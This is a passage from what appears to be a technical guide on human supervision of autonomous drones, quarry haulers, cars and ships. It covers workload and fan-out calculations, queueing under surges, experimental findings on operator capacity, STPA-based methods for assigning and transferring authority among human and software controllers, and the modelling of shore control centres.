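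## Estimating the supervisor's workload

Grouping the jobs in a control structure can show which ones need judgement and which depend on each other, but one person may still not have time to do them all. The calculation for checking this comes from human-factors research and queueing theory. It starts with how often each group of jobs needs the supervisor's attention, how long she spends on it each time, and how long it can wait for her.

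### Adding up the calls

*FleetScape*, the paper on supervising drones through a mixed-reality display, works through an example in which one pilot looks after a fleet that photographs buildings. The researchers timed pilots in trial runs and estimated how often each drone would need something:

| Call | How often, per drone | Pilot's time per call | Share of the pilot's time, per drone | While the call waits |
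|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a drone that has finished charging | Every 526 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.95% | The drone sits on its pad |
| Reroute a drone to improve coverage | Every 1,050 seconds | 51 seconds | 4.85% | The drone keeps to its own plan |
| Fly a drone by hand after a collision warning or loss of GPS | Every 1,050 seconds | 38 seconds | 3.63% | The drone stops and may drift in the wind |

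Each share is the time per call divided by the interval between calls. The researchers set no limits on waiting, so the last column is a rough guide based on how their simulated drones behave.

Utilisation is the share of time a supervisor spends on calls. Each drone takes up 9.43% of the pilot's time, so utilisation is 47% with five drones and 94% with ten. With fifteen it would be 141%, which is impossible.

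The breakdown is more useful than the total. Launches are the most frequent calls but add little to the load. Rerouting makes up half the load, but the pilot can skip it because the drones also choose their own routes. Some pilots with fifteen drones did skip it and only stepped in to deal with alerts. A supervisor whose load goes over 100% will probably drop whatever seems least urgent, so the analyst should find out what that would be. These pilots gave up efficiency, but a supervisor who approves plans might stop reading them properly.

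### Fan-out and waiting time

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the basic formula, which comes from research on ground robots:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. If a drone can run for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can keep 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 drones going. The "+ 1" is the drone the person is helping.

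*FleetScape* uses an equivalent version, which divides the interval between calls by the average time per call. That gives 263 / 24.8, or about 10.6 drones. The paper calls this the theoretical optimum, but it would keep the pilot busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation, which here corresponds to about 7 drones. *FleetScape* treats 10.6 as an upper bound and 5 to 10 as the practical range. Most of the professional pilots in its test thought five was realistic for real flights.

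The basic formula leaves out the time that vehicles spend waiting for the supervisor. Cummings and Mitchell add it to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Waiting time (WT) is the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the supervisor deals with another one, plus the time it needs help but she hasn't noticed. If the drone in the example waits 2 minutes for each minute of help, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

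An experiment tested this on 12 people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The software ranged from a plain timetable to a system that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The cut was 36 percent for the most automated version, so drones had to wait even when software did the arming and firing. Operators of that version still had to judge whether each action was appropriate and change routes when the mission changed.

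Waiting because operators had not noticed a problem made up 63 percent of waiting time in calmer sessions and 72 percent in busier ones. Operators did badly with a version that highlighted future busy periods and suggested schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

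The extended formula counts some minutes twice. When drone A waits because the operator is helping drone B, those minutes count as waiting for A and as interaction for B. The result is therefore better read as a penalty for leaving vehicles unattended than as the number of vehicles that would fill the operator's time. Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, and the measurements came from fleets of four. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer through inattention, and that a simulation including this effect matched their data better. A simulation like theirs seems better for comparing fleet sizes than one fixed waiting time.

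Interaction time is also easy to underestimate, because it should include the time the supervisor needs to understand the situation. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, measured this time separately from the intervention itself for several kinds of intervention by operators of semi-autonomous vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate the two, because they couldn't tell from mouse clicks when an operator had finished reorienting herself.

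### When requests arrive together

Averages can hide a lot of waiting. Suppose that one person helps 40 vehicles, and each asks for one minute of help once an hour. That is 40 minutes of work an hour, a utilisation of 67%. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of

(time per call) × U / (1 − U),

where U is utilisation. At 67% the wait is about 2 minutes, and at 90% it is 9 minutes. As U approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit, which is why a fleet as large as the fan-out formula allows would work badly.

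Now suppose a storm triples the requests from every vehicle. The supervisor gets 120 minutes of work an hour, a load of 200%, and the queue grows by about one vehicle a minute. It eventually levels off, but only because a vehicle that is already waiting can't send another request. At that point about 20 of the 40 vehicles are standing still, and each waits about 19 minutes for a one-minute answer. After the storm, the supervisor needs roughly 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

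To keep the load at 67% during the storm, the company would need three people. A second person would bring it down only to 100%. The fan-out formula can't show this because it treats vehicles as independent, and a storm, a network fault or a bad software update can affect all of them together. The analyst can use the coupling between components to find such shared causes, then work out the load for the worst hour as well as the average one. (A later section looks at how robotaxi companies staff their remote help.)

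### Calls that cannot wait

A two-minute wait for a supervisor is acceptable for a delivery robot that has stopped in front of a parked van, but too long for a car about to merge onto a motorway. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) analysed the merging problem mathematically in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*. Their system calls a remote supervisor when the merging car and a car already on the road could both reach the merge point within 5 to 8 seconds, the time people in one earlier setting needed to take over a vehicle safely.

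These calls can't join a queue. If every supervisor is busy, the car merges without one. With k supervisors, the share of calls that nobody can take is

P = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!),

where a is the number of calls per minute multiplied by the average length of a call in minutes. For the 40 vehicles above, a = 2/3. If their requests couldn't wait, the results would be:

| Supervisors | Calls that find everyone busy, normal hour (a = 2/3) | Calls that find everyone busy, storm (a = 2) |
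|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 9.5% |

A fleet that one person could comfortably handle when calls can wait therefore needs at least four people when calls can't wait, and even they can't keep up during the storm.

Sharing supervisors across fleets leaves far fewer urgent calls unanswered. If ten fleets of 40 vehicles each have one supervisor, 40% of urgent calls go unanswered. If the same ten supervisors serve all 400 vehicles together, the figure falls to about 7%, because all ten are rarely busy at once.

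Hickert and colleagues show that preventing the calls helps even more. If automated cars already on the road adjust their speed to make room, fewer merges need a supervisor, and the number of supervisors needed per car falls as more cars cooperate. The study included no tests on people, and the model assumes that a free supervisor is ready immediately. It also assumes that calls arrive independently, which they don't in the storm.

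### How many vehicles can one person handle?

Two older estimates are still cited. Johnson and colleagues report that operators could control only 4 to 5 vehicles but could supervise around 12, citing two 2007 papers by Cummings and colleagues. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the 4 to 5 vehicles were drones that already flew themselves, and the 12 were expendable weapons. Both estimates reflect the software and missions of that time, so they are mainly of historical interest.

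Newer experiments separate the parts of the job more carefully. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, studied what happens when several automated cars ask for help at the same moment. Each of 23 participants guided simulated cars through road works in three ways:

- Path planning: the car suggests up to three paths and the person picks one.
- Waypoint guidance: the person clicks points on the road, and the system connects them.
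- Trajectory guidance: the person draws the path by dragging the mouse.

Participants received one to four requests at once and had 120 seconds to resolve them all. They rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and other factors. The average rating on its 20-point scale was 6.1 for path planning, 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for trajectories. Participants missed more as the number of requests grew, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw paths.

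Part of the reason is how much work each method takes. At the default zoom, a car needed at least three inputs to get through the road works with path planning, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn trajectories. The choice of interface therefore changes the interaction time in the fan-out formula, and a company may be able to serve more cars with a better interface, without hiring anyone. Path planning only works if the car can propose a good path, which it always could in this experiment.

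Colley and colleagues suggest one to three simultaneous requests as a suitable range. They narrow this to two because they say satisfaction peaked there. That seems to be a misreading, since they state that lower scores on their satisfaction scale are better, and two requests scored higher than one.

The range of one to three counts open requests and is a poor guide to fleet size. If each of 40 cars sends one request an hour and each request stays open for two minutes, more than three requests are open about 5% of the time. If the request rate triples, that rises to 57%. The participants were also young, rested and new to the job, they had nothing to monitor between requests, and the simulation had no video delay.

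*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) studied monitoring on its own. Its 24 participants watched three to nine simulated cars in a suburb modelled on Coventry. They only had to spot cars that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator. They did best with five to seven cars.

According to the paper's abstract, people could manage temporary surges of up to nine vehicles without significant loss of performance. But Coventry University's press release about the same research, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance dropped considerably at nine and that one person can safely monitor up to five. Five is the safer figure for a staffing rule.

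Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. Hickert and colleagues allow 5 to 8 seconds for a merge, so even a supervisor who is free may respond too late. The delay also matters for less urgent calls. *FleetScape* allows the pilot 5 seconds to get oriented before a launch or a manual flight, and changing that to 13 seconds lowers its fan-out from 10.6 to about 8.5.

### Cars and drones are different work

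The fan-out formula gives every vehicle the same weight, but some types of vehicle are harder to watch than others. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* compared a ground vehicle with a drone. Its 18 participants watched one simulated vehicle at a time as up to three other vehicles approached it. These threats could come from eight positions around the ground vehicle and fourteen positions, at three heights, around the drone. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of a threat, or both.

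They rated their workload 15 to 20 percent higher for the drone. They also rated their situational awareness, meaning how well they knew what was happening around the vehicle:

| | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The vest improved awareness without significantly changing workload. The comparison between car and drone is harder to interpret, because the drone had both more possible threats and a more complicated vibration pattern. Still, a company that uses both drones and ground vehicles shouldn't assume the same interaction time for each.

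The study provides little evidence about how many vehicles a person can supervise or whether she would notice a threat unprompted. Participants watched a single vehicle, heard a tone when the danger began, and had unlimited time to answer.

### Too little to do

People lose track of a system when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded. The formulas leave out boredom, so they all imply that fewer calls are better. If the supervisor has four vehicles that each need one minute an hour, her utilisation is 7%, and she gets a call about every 15 minutes. A call may still wait two minutes because she is looking at something else, which is as long as the average wait when she is busy with 40 vehicles, and she will probably need longer to understand it.

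Underload can also make people do too much. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, participants with only three cars tended to ask the remote operator to take over when the car needed no help. These requests create work for the operator and add handovers, which have their own risks. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) designed a display for the same kind of job, showing how long a car has been stationary and giving a visual alert. The display reduced unnecessary interventions.

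Giving a bored supervisor more vehicles is the obvious remedy, but it uses up the spare capacity she needs in a storm. It might be better to give her useful work that she can drop at once, such as planning later missions. An analyst should set a lower limit on the load as well as an upper one, although there is little evidence for where to put it. Shifts can last hours, whereas the missions in *FleetScape* lasted seven minutes, the sessions in Cummings and Mitchell half an hour, and the trials in Colley and colleagues two minutes. None of these can show how a person responds to the first alarm after a quiet night. (The section on ships covers measured takeover times.)

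### Measuring workload

Estimates like these need checking against real people, and every common measure has a blind spot:

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Logs the time a person spends on calls | Watching and thinking that involve no clicks; problems nobody noticed |
| NASA-TLX | The person rates the demands of a task afterwards | Short peaks during the task |
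| Bedford scale | Yes-or-no questions lead to one rating of spare capacity, from 1 to 10 | Which part of the job used up the capacity |
| SART | The person rates the demands on her attention, how much attention she had, and how well she understood | Whether her understanding was correct |
| SAGAT | The experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the screen and asks what is happening | Anything between freezes |
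| Missed requests and delays | Software logs performance | A person who is coping but close to her limit |
| Eye tracking and heart rate | Sensors record continuously | Why the signal changed |

The questionnaires for awareness and workload also overlap. SART adds the ratings for attention and understanding and subtracts the rating for demand, so a harder task lowers the awareness score even if the person knows exactly what is going on. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* found that people who reported more demand on SART also reported more workload on NASA-TLX, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90. The paper takes this as support for the theory that awareness and workload draw on the same limited attention. A simpler explanation for part of the correlation is that people answered nearly the same question on two questionnaires,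 one after the other.

Eye tracking can miss changes in workload that people report. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, average workload ratings rose from 7.8 with two requests to 9.5 with four, but participants divided their gaze among the parts of the screen in almost the same way.

The test of *FleetScape* used several measures, which gave conflicting results on whether ten drones were too many for one pilot. The six pilots covered almost as many inspection points per drone with ten drones as with five (38.2 against 39.6). But their average score on freeze questions about the state of the drones, such as how many had stopped and why, fell from 0.86 to 0.63 out of 1. A company that tracked only coverage would have given each pilot ten drones, and might not have discovered that pilots knew less about their drones until several needed help at once.

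## Assigning and transferring authority

A supervisor can have plenty of time to make decisions and still be unable to prevent an accident if the design gives her the wrong commands. For each command in the control structure, designers have to decide who may give it, who may veto it (block it before it takes effect) and who may override it (replace it afterwards). STPA can show that a choice is dangerous, but it has no rule for choosing. Two extensions from MIT, STPA-Teaming and STPA-Coordination, help analysts check these choices when people and machines share control or transfer it to each other.

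### Giving authority to someone who can use it

A sensible first test is whether one controller has everything needed to prevent a given hazard: responsibility for preventing it, authority to give the right command, feedback that shows when to give it, and enough time. The first three follow from how STPA builds a control structure. Time needs a separate check because a correct command can arrive too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyses a coding agent inside an AI company, identifies slow monitoring and slow intervention as reasons a sound command may have no effect.

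Suppose the quarry's site operator is given a stop button, so that she has the responsibility, the command and a live map. Her ability to prevent a collision then depends on how quickly she reacts. People in the Coventry experiment took 13 seconds on average, and a hauler driving at 5 metres per second covers 65 metres in that time. If the hauler needs another 10 metres to stop, it must be at least 75 metres from the workers when the danger appears, and further away if she reacts more slowly. At shorter distances, the hauler itself needs the authority to stop and sensors that can detect people. Her button still helps with slower problems, such as a hauler heading for a closed road.

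The same reasoning gives different answers for different groups of jobs. For the four survey drones, one possible arrangement is:

| Group of jobs | Who commands | Who may veto | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone level | Its autopilot | Nobody, as there is no time | The operator, by ordering it to land |
| Avoiding another drone seconds away | Avoidance software on both drones | Nobody | The operator, once the drones are apart |
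| Detours, minutes ahead | The operator, from the planner's proposals | The drone, if the route is no longer clear | The operator, by withdrawing her approval |
| Choosing fields to survey | The operator | The planner, if a field lies in closed airspace | The manager |

Commands that strongly affect each other, such as the approvals for two crossing routes, are best kept with one controller.

### When one controller acts and another is responsible

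The most common way to fail the test is to give authority to software and leave the responsibility with a person. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 paper led by NASA. Their example is an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and flies on its wings. Pilots can have trouble controlling it as it slows to land, so designers have proposed an automatic hover mode. If the software switches to hover below a certain speed, the pilot is still responsible for the landing and has to keep checking what the software is doing.

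A simulation can measure the extra work of that checking. Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on research at Georgia Tech from 2006 to 2010, describes a model of an airliner's descent and approach. The researchers divided the work between pilot and automation in four ways, from highly automated to mostly manual. For each division, they marked the functions where authority and responsibility did not match, and added the monitoring that each mismatch made necessary. They counted these monitoring actions and totaled their duration for each simulated flight, separately from the pilot's other monitoring. The full design combined the four divisions with three pilot working styles, four scenarios (including a late descent and an unexpected tailwind) and three limits on the number of tasks the pilot could handle, for a total of 144 combinations.

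An analyst can correct a workload estimate by including the time an operator spends checking automated changes she is responsible for. Suppose the planner can change a drone's route without the operator's approval, and does so every two minutes for each of four drones. If the operator is responsible for the routes and needs 10 seconds to check each change, the checks take up 4 × 10 / 120, or 33%, of her time. An estimate based only on calls from the drones would omit this time, because the route changes produce no calls.

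The Georgia Tech pilots were computer models, so the figures describe the monitoring that a division of work requires, which real people may not do. A later project at Penn State, summarised by Neogi and colleagues, used the same modelling framework to study incomplete monitoring. Amy Pritchett's group simulated a day of cookie deliveries by drone, with five electric vehicles flying 30 missions. One vehicle had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The group tried several forms of monitoring, and none detected the degraded battery perfectly. Accuracy depended on which agent had which information and when the check took place. More monitoring also meant more work and more messages.

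The project's explanation for missed checks seems right. A late delivery has immediate consequences, while a skipped check usually goes unnoticed if nothing is wrong. Airline procedures explicitly require crews to monitor, and Pritchett's group suggests that new kinds of operation may need similar procedures.

Neogi and colleagues reject the usual conclusion that people are bad at monitoring. They point out that Fitts, in the report often cited for this, says only that people are poor *passive* monitors. A designer could therefore give a drone operator a reason to look at each battery reading by having her compare it with the energy the next flight needs before she releases the drone.

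Designers can deal with a mismatch between authority and responsibility by giving the command to the person who is responsible, making someone else responsible, or accepting the mismatch and providing the time and information for monitoring. The second option is difficult because a company can't discipline or retrain route-planning software as it would an employee. In practice, the responsibility moves to whoever designed the software or approved its use, and those people aren't there when the drones converge.

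### Why a fixed hierarchy isn't enough

Showing authority by height in the drawing works well as long as the arrangement stays fixed. But HX 01 answers to Fleet Control at some times and to the remote operator at others, and a drawing of either arrangement shows little about the change between them. In the lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson contrasts coordination, in which controllers benefit from each other's actions, with a master–slave relationship. Controllers may need to coordinate because of how the organisation divides the work, because the order of their actions matters, because each needs something from the other, or because they share a resource.

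Kopeikin and colleagues describe nine dynamics that an analyst should look for in such systems. The examples here come from the quarry and the survey drones:

| Dynamic | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent | Fleet Control and the remote operator agree on who has HX 01 |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers adjust their actions to each other directly | Two drones settle which one will climb |
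| Mutually closing control loops | One controller helps another complete a loop | The loader driver tells the remote operator what is behind the hauler |
| Shared authority | Several controllers can give the same command | The site operator and the hauler's own sensors can both stop it |
| Transfer of authority | A command passes from one controller to another | The remote operator takes over HX 01 |
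| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes | In a storm, drones may land without approval |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who is above whom changes | In an emergency, the remote operator can overrule Fleet Control |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | A second drone operator comes in to help during a storm |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | A hauler loses its radio link behind a rock face |

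Several dynamics can occur together. When a second drone operator arrives during a storm, she joins the team, takes over some of the drones, and needs to learn quickly what the first operator knows about them. An analyst who treats this as a single handover could miss that the second operator may get control before she has this information.

Kopeikin and colleagues also describe seven features of how controllers are connected. One is whether they exchange messages, only observe each other, or have to predict what the other will do. Another is whether designers developed the controllers together or the controllers first interact in the field. A hauler and an excavator from different manufacturers may have no shared way to signal that they are about to move, so each must predict the other's movements.

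To see how common the dynamics are, Kopeikin and colleagues categorised 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including drone light shows and aircraft that work with crewed jets. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of the dynamics than systems already in use. The team acknowledges that the sample is not representative, and planned systems may also look more cooperative because teamwork is easier to describe than to build. Still, designers intend to build systems that a fixed hierarchy describes badly, and cars raise similar problems. Monkhouse developed a hazard analysis for shared control in automated driving and tested it on features ranging from driver assistance to a highly automated vehicle, working with engineers from Oxbotica on the latter.

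### Unsafe combinations of commands

Standard STPA examines one controller's command at a time, so it can miss hazards in which each controller acts reasonably but their combined actions are dangerous. Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends STPA to cover such cases with a method called STPA-Teaming.

The first change is to the control structure. Each controller's process model now includes the other controllers as well as the process, and the diagram has arrows for messages and observations between controllers. For HX 01, Fleet Control's model would have to include what the remote operator is doing, and the remote operator's model would include what Fleet Control has just ordered.

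The analyst then looks for unsafe combinations of control actions. With two controllers and two commands, each controller either gives or doesn't give each command, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Suppose HX 01 is rolling towards a mechanic during a handover. Fleet Control and the remote operator can each order "drive on" or "stop", and without a new order the hauler keeps rolling. The 16 combinations fall into four groups:

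| Commands the hauler receives | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "stop", no "drive on" | 3 | Safe, if it stops in time |
| At least one "drive on", no "stop" | 3 | Unsafe |
| Neither command | 1 | Unsafe |
| Both commands | 9 | Depends on which command wins |

More than half of the combinations depend on which command takes priority, a design decision that may be missing from both controllers' lists of unsafe commands. All nine are safe in this situation if "stop" always takes priority, whoever sends it, but some are deadly if the latest command does.

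Timing needs a separate table. The analyst lists the orders in which one controller can start or end a command relative to the other, which gives eight cases for two controllers and two commands. If Fleet Control ends its control of HX 01 before the remote operator takes over, nobody controls the hauler in between. If the remote operator starts first, both control it briefly. A design can tolerate either case if the hauler stops whenever it has no confirmed controller and obeys a stop order from either side until the handover is complete.

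Kopeikin's procedure covers four authority problems that occur in teams. In the quarry, they could look like this:

- Gap: the remote operator and Fleet Control each leave a danger to the other, and nobody stops the hauler.
- Overlap: both send HX 01 driving commands.
- Transfer: HX 01 changes controllers at the wrong moment, or one side doesn't know that it has changed.
- Mismatch: Fleet Control moves the hauler, but the remote operator is responsible for what it hits.

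Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. With n controllers and m commands there are 2^(n×m) combinations, so three controllers with four commands have 4,096, before considering context or order. Kopeikin's algorithm starts at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. The table for HX 01 shows why this can work. An analyst can first ask only whether *anybody* gives each command, which leaves 2² = 4 rows for the quarry and 2⁴ = 16 for three controllers with four commands. The analyst then needs to ask *who* gave a command only where the answer could change the result.

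This shortcut can hide a hazard, because "somebody orders stop" doesn't distinguish the remote operator's command, which may travel over a radio link that has just failed, from Fleet Control's, which doesn't use that link. Neogi and colleagues note that refining the analysis with the nine dynamics can expose unsafe combinations that a more abstract version would hide.

The last step explains how an unsafe combination could come about. The analyst first considers how each controller might reason, then looks for causes inside each controller, then for causes in how the controllers work together, using the nine dynamics as prompts, and finally for other causes. For example, there are several possible reasons why nobody stops HX 01. The remote operator may have released the hauler and assumed that Fleet Control would look after it. Fleet Control may not have received the release. Or both may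 know who is in control, but the one in control can't see the mechanic and the one who can see him has no stop command. A confirmed handover fixes the first two problems, but the third requires giving a stop command to whoever can see the mechanic.

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft whose pilots share mission tasks with uncrewed aircraft, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a second analysis usually finds something new, particularly when its author designed it to look for one type of problem. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, with only one team using STPA-Teaming. Neogi and colleagues note that finding new scenarios still relies on rules of thumb, so two analysts may list different scenarios.

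### Swapping roles on a Norwegian drone course

Kip Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, introduced STPA-Coordination, a related method that applies to people who swap roles. It gives analysts four types of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination to check. The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding, and are different from Kopeikin's nine dynamics. Johnson compared the method's results with official analyses of drones sharing airspace with other aircraft and of one of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. The method identified additional hazardous scenarios and recommendations for the drones, and additional contributing causes for the Patriot incident.

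*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to the Valkyrie programme, which the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment uses to train and certify operators of small groups of drones. The five-day course has a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of real flights. Trainees manage up to three drones and take turns in two roles. The mission operator assigns tasks and watches the results, while the vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries.

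The data came from voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes, instructors' debriefings and reviews after each exercise. The detailed analysis covers two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts cut the first one short, and the trainees finished the second under low cloud and in poor visibility.

The most relevant problem was that trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion, especially while switching roles, and this delayed tasks. For example, when the mission operator says "bring drone 2 back", the vehicle operator should do it immediately if she has authority over him, but if they are equals, he might finish landing drone 1 first. When they have just swapped seats, each may still be applying the rule for the previous role because, in Kopeikin's terms, their understanding of the hierarchy lags behind the change.

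Trainees also missed cues or reacted late when the system produced too many alerts, such as repeated announcements of a new detection. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but trainees weren't sure which sensor the drones would prioritize or whether a drone would continue an earlier task. An operator who doesn't know whether a task is still active may order it again or wrongly assume it is under way.

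Stensrud and colleagues turned these problems into design constraints and training:

| Problem | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Orders mistaken for suggestions, and the reverse | Show on the screen who has command authority in each role; practise switching roles |
| Too many alerts | Filter alerts and put the important ones first |
| Uncertainty about what a drone will do next | Show the status of each task and explain the drone's choices |
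| Lost links and low batteries | Strengthen the software that brings drones down safely |

The paper concludes that these measures directly improved clarity of authority and the operators' ability to predict what the drones would do. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper reports no comparison of trainees before and after the changes. Two sessions on one day can show that confusion over authority happens in practice, but not how often. The paper also warns that simulators lack the time pressure and emotional stress of real operations. A company that wants to know whether its operators can swap roles safely should therefore rehearse the swap in bad weather with a drone that needs attention, as well as at a desk.

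### Who should have the last word

The approve-or-deny drone study left open what should happen if the operator doesn't decide in time. Some engineers want a person to have the final override in every case, while others would let automation have it when a person can't react fast enough. (Remote assistants who only advise a robotaxi have no such override, and a later section covers them.)

Accidents involving thrust reversers provide some of the best evidence for letting humans override software. Besides the Moscow accident described earlier, Leveson describes one in Warsaw, where an Airbus A320 hydroplaned after touching down. The software still treated the aircraft as airborne, so the pilots couldn't activate the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In both accidents, the pilots knew they were on the ground, but the software with the authority to block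 the reversers lacked that information.

People also handle problems that no designer expected. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. In roughly a quarter of the incidents (0.55 × 0.45), then, pilots had to work out their own response. Because the study covers only incidents that ended well, the figures don't measure how often a pilot's improvisation made things worse. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett argues more broadly that it is a mistake to design autonomy that "grabs the controls" and leaves people as passive overseers.

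The first reason to give authority to automation is that a person may not have time to act. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an eight-rotor aircraft whose control system fails catastrophically, where it is unclear whether a pilot could do anything. They advise against counting on a pilot's response in a safety analysis if the pilot lacks the time, awareness or practised skill to make it. The Patriot operators in Iraq had a veto but lacked the time and awareness to use it.

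A flight simulator experiment in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* also favours automation. Non-pilots worked with an automated pilot on a maritime surveillance mission. One version of the automated pilot followed waypoints and relied on the person to intervene before the aircraft flew over enemy ships that could damage it. The other avoided the ships by itself, which led to less damage and more predictable results but longer missions. However, the designers knew about this danger and had programmed the software to avoid it, which is the easiest case for automation.

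A simple calculation shows where the two sides really disagree. Suppose the automation takes a wrong emergency action with probability p. A person with a veto blocks a wrong action with probability c, but also blocks a right action with probability f. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the veto helps only when

p × c > (1 − p) × f, or p > f / (c + f).

A hurried person with a veto might block half of the automation's wrong actions and 2% of its right ones. The veto helps only if the automation is wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. With a minute to think, the same person might block 90% of the wrong actions and 0.5% of the right ones, and the threshold falls to about 0.6%. If the automation is wrong in 1% of emergencies, the veto does more harm than good unless the person has that minute to think.

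The numbers are invented, and p is the hardest to estimate. Automation that is wrong 1% of the time overall may be wrong 20% of the time in a situation its designers never considered, and then even a hurried veto is valuable. Supporters of human override are mostly thinking of those situations, while supporters of automatic override are thinking of frequent, well-understood emergencies. Letting the person override only in unfamiliar situations would satisfy both, but software often can't detect that a situation is unfamiliar, as happened on the runway in Warsaw.

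It seems better to assign authority separately for each command than to give the human or the software final authority over all of them. The hauler should be able to stop for a pedestrian without permission, because an unnecessary stop does little harm and the site operator can't react in time. She can release it afterwards, when there is time to look. Thrust reversers are a harder case because people can die if the reversers stay locked on a short runway or open in the air. If designers keep the lock, they should at least make sure the pilots are alerted immediately when the software blocks a command. A clear warning might have kept the Moscow pilots from adding engine power.

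Companies can also check how they assigned authority by recording every veto and override and later working out whether each was right. It takes a long time to learn much this way. At an error rate of 1%, a thousand emergency actions would include only about ten wrong ones, and most fleets will hopefully never have that many emergencies. Simulated emergencies can provide more cases, provided that some of them are new to the software's designers.

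## Ships supervised from shore

An autonomous cargo ship can sail under software control while people on land watch it from a remote operation centre, also called a shore control centre. Operators at one such centre already supervise the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship. Operators usually have more time to make decisions about ships than about drones or quarry haulers, but ships need a lot of room to turn or stop, and there may be nobody on board to fix problems.

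### Drawing the ship from its crew's work

Analysts who wanted to apply STPA to these ships had very little information from which to draw a control structure. Designers were developing collision avoidance and object recognition separately, and had published almost nothing about how the parts would work together. In a 2018 hazard analysis, Wróbel and colleagues named their own control structure as a major limitation.

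In *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*, a study led from Aalto University in Finland, Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020) started from existing ships. They assumed that software would take over the crew's jobs one by one, so a description of those jobs would also describe the software's.

They first combined the literature on autonomous ships with the seafarers' duties in the international convention on training and watchkeeping. This gave them an outline of the ship, with the shore centre at the top. They then drew the organisations around it, using a code that sets out the duties of member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Together, the drawings have these layers:

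| Layer | Controllers | What they send down |
|---|---|---|
| International | IMO | Regulations |
| National | Maritime administrations, acting as flag state (where the ship is registered), port state or coastal state | National rules |
| Companies and services | Shipping company, port services, vessel traffic service | Company procedures, traffic guidance |
| Shore centre | Operators | Supervision, and control in emergencies or complex situations |
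| Whole ship | "Virtual captain" software | Orders to each ship function |
| One function | For example, the navigation system | "Plan the route", "avoid collision" |

In Chaal and colleagues' control structure, the shore centre answers to the flag state (through the shipping company), the port state and the coastal state, because nobody knew which administration would be responsible for remote operation. If the company told an operator to wait outside a harbour and the port told her to bring the ship in, the diagram wouldn't show which order to follow.

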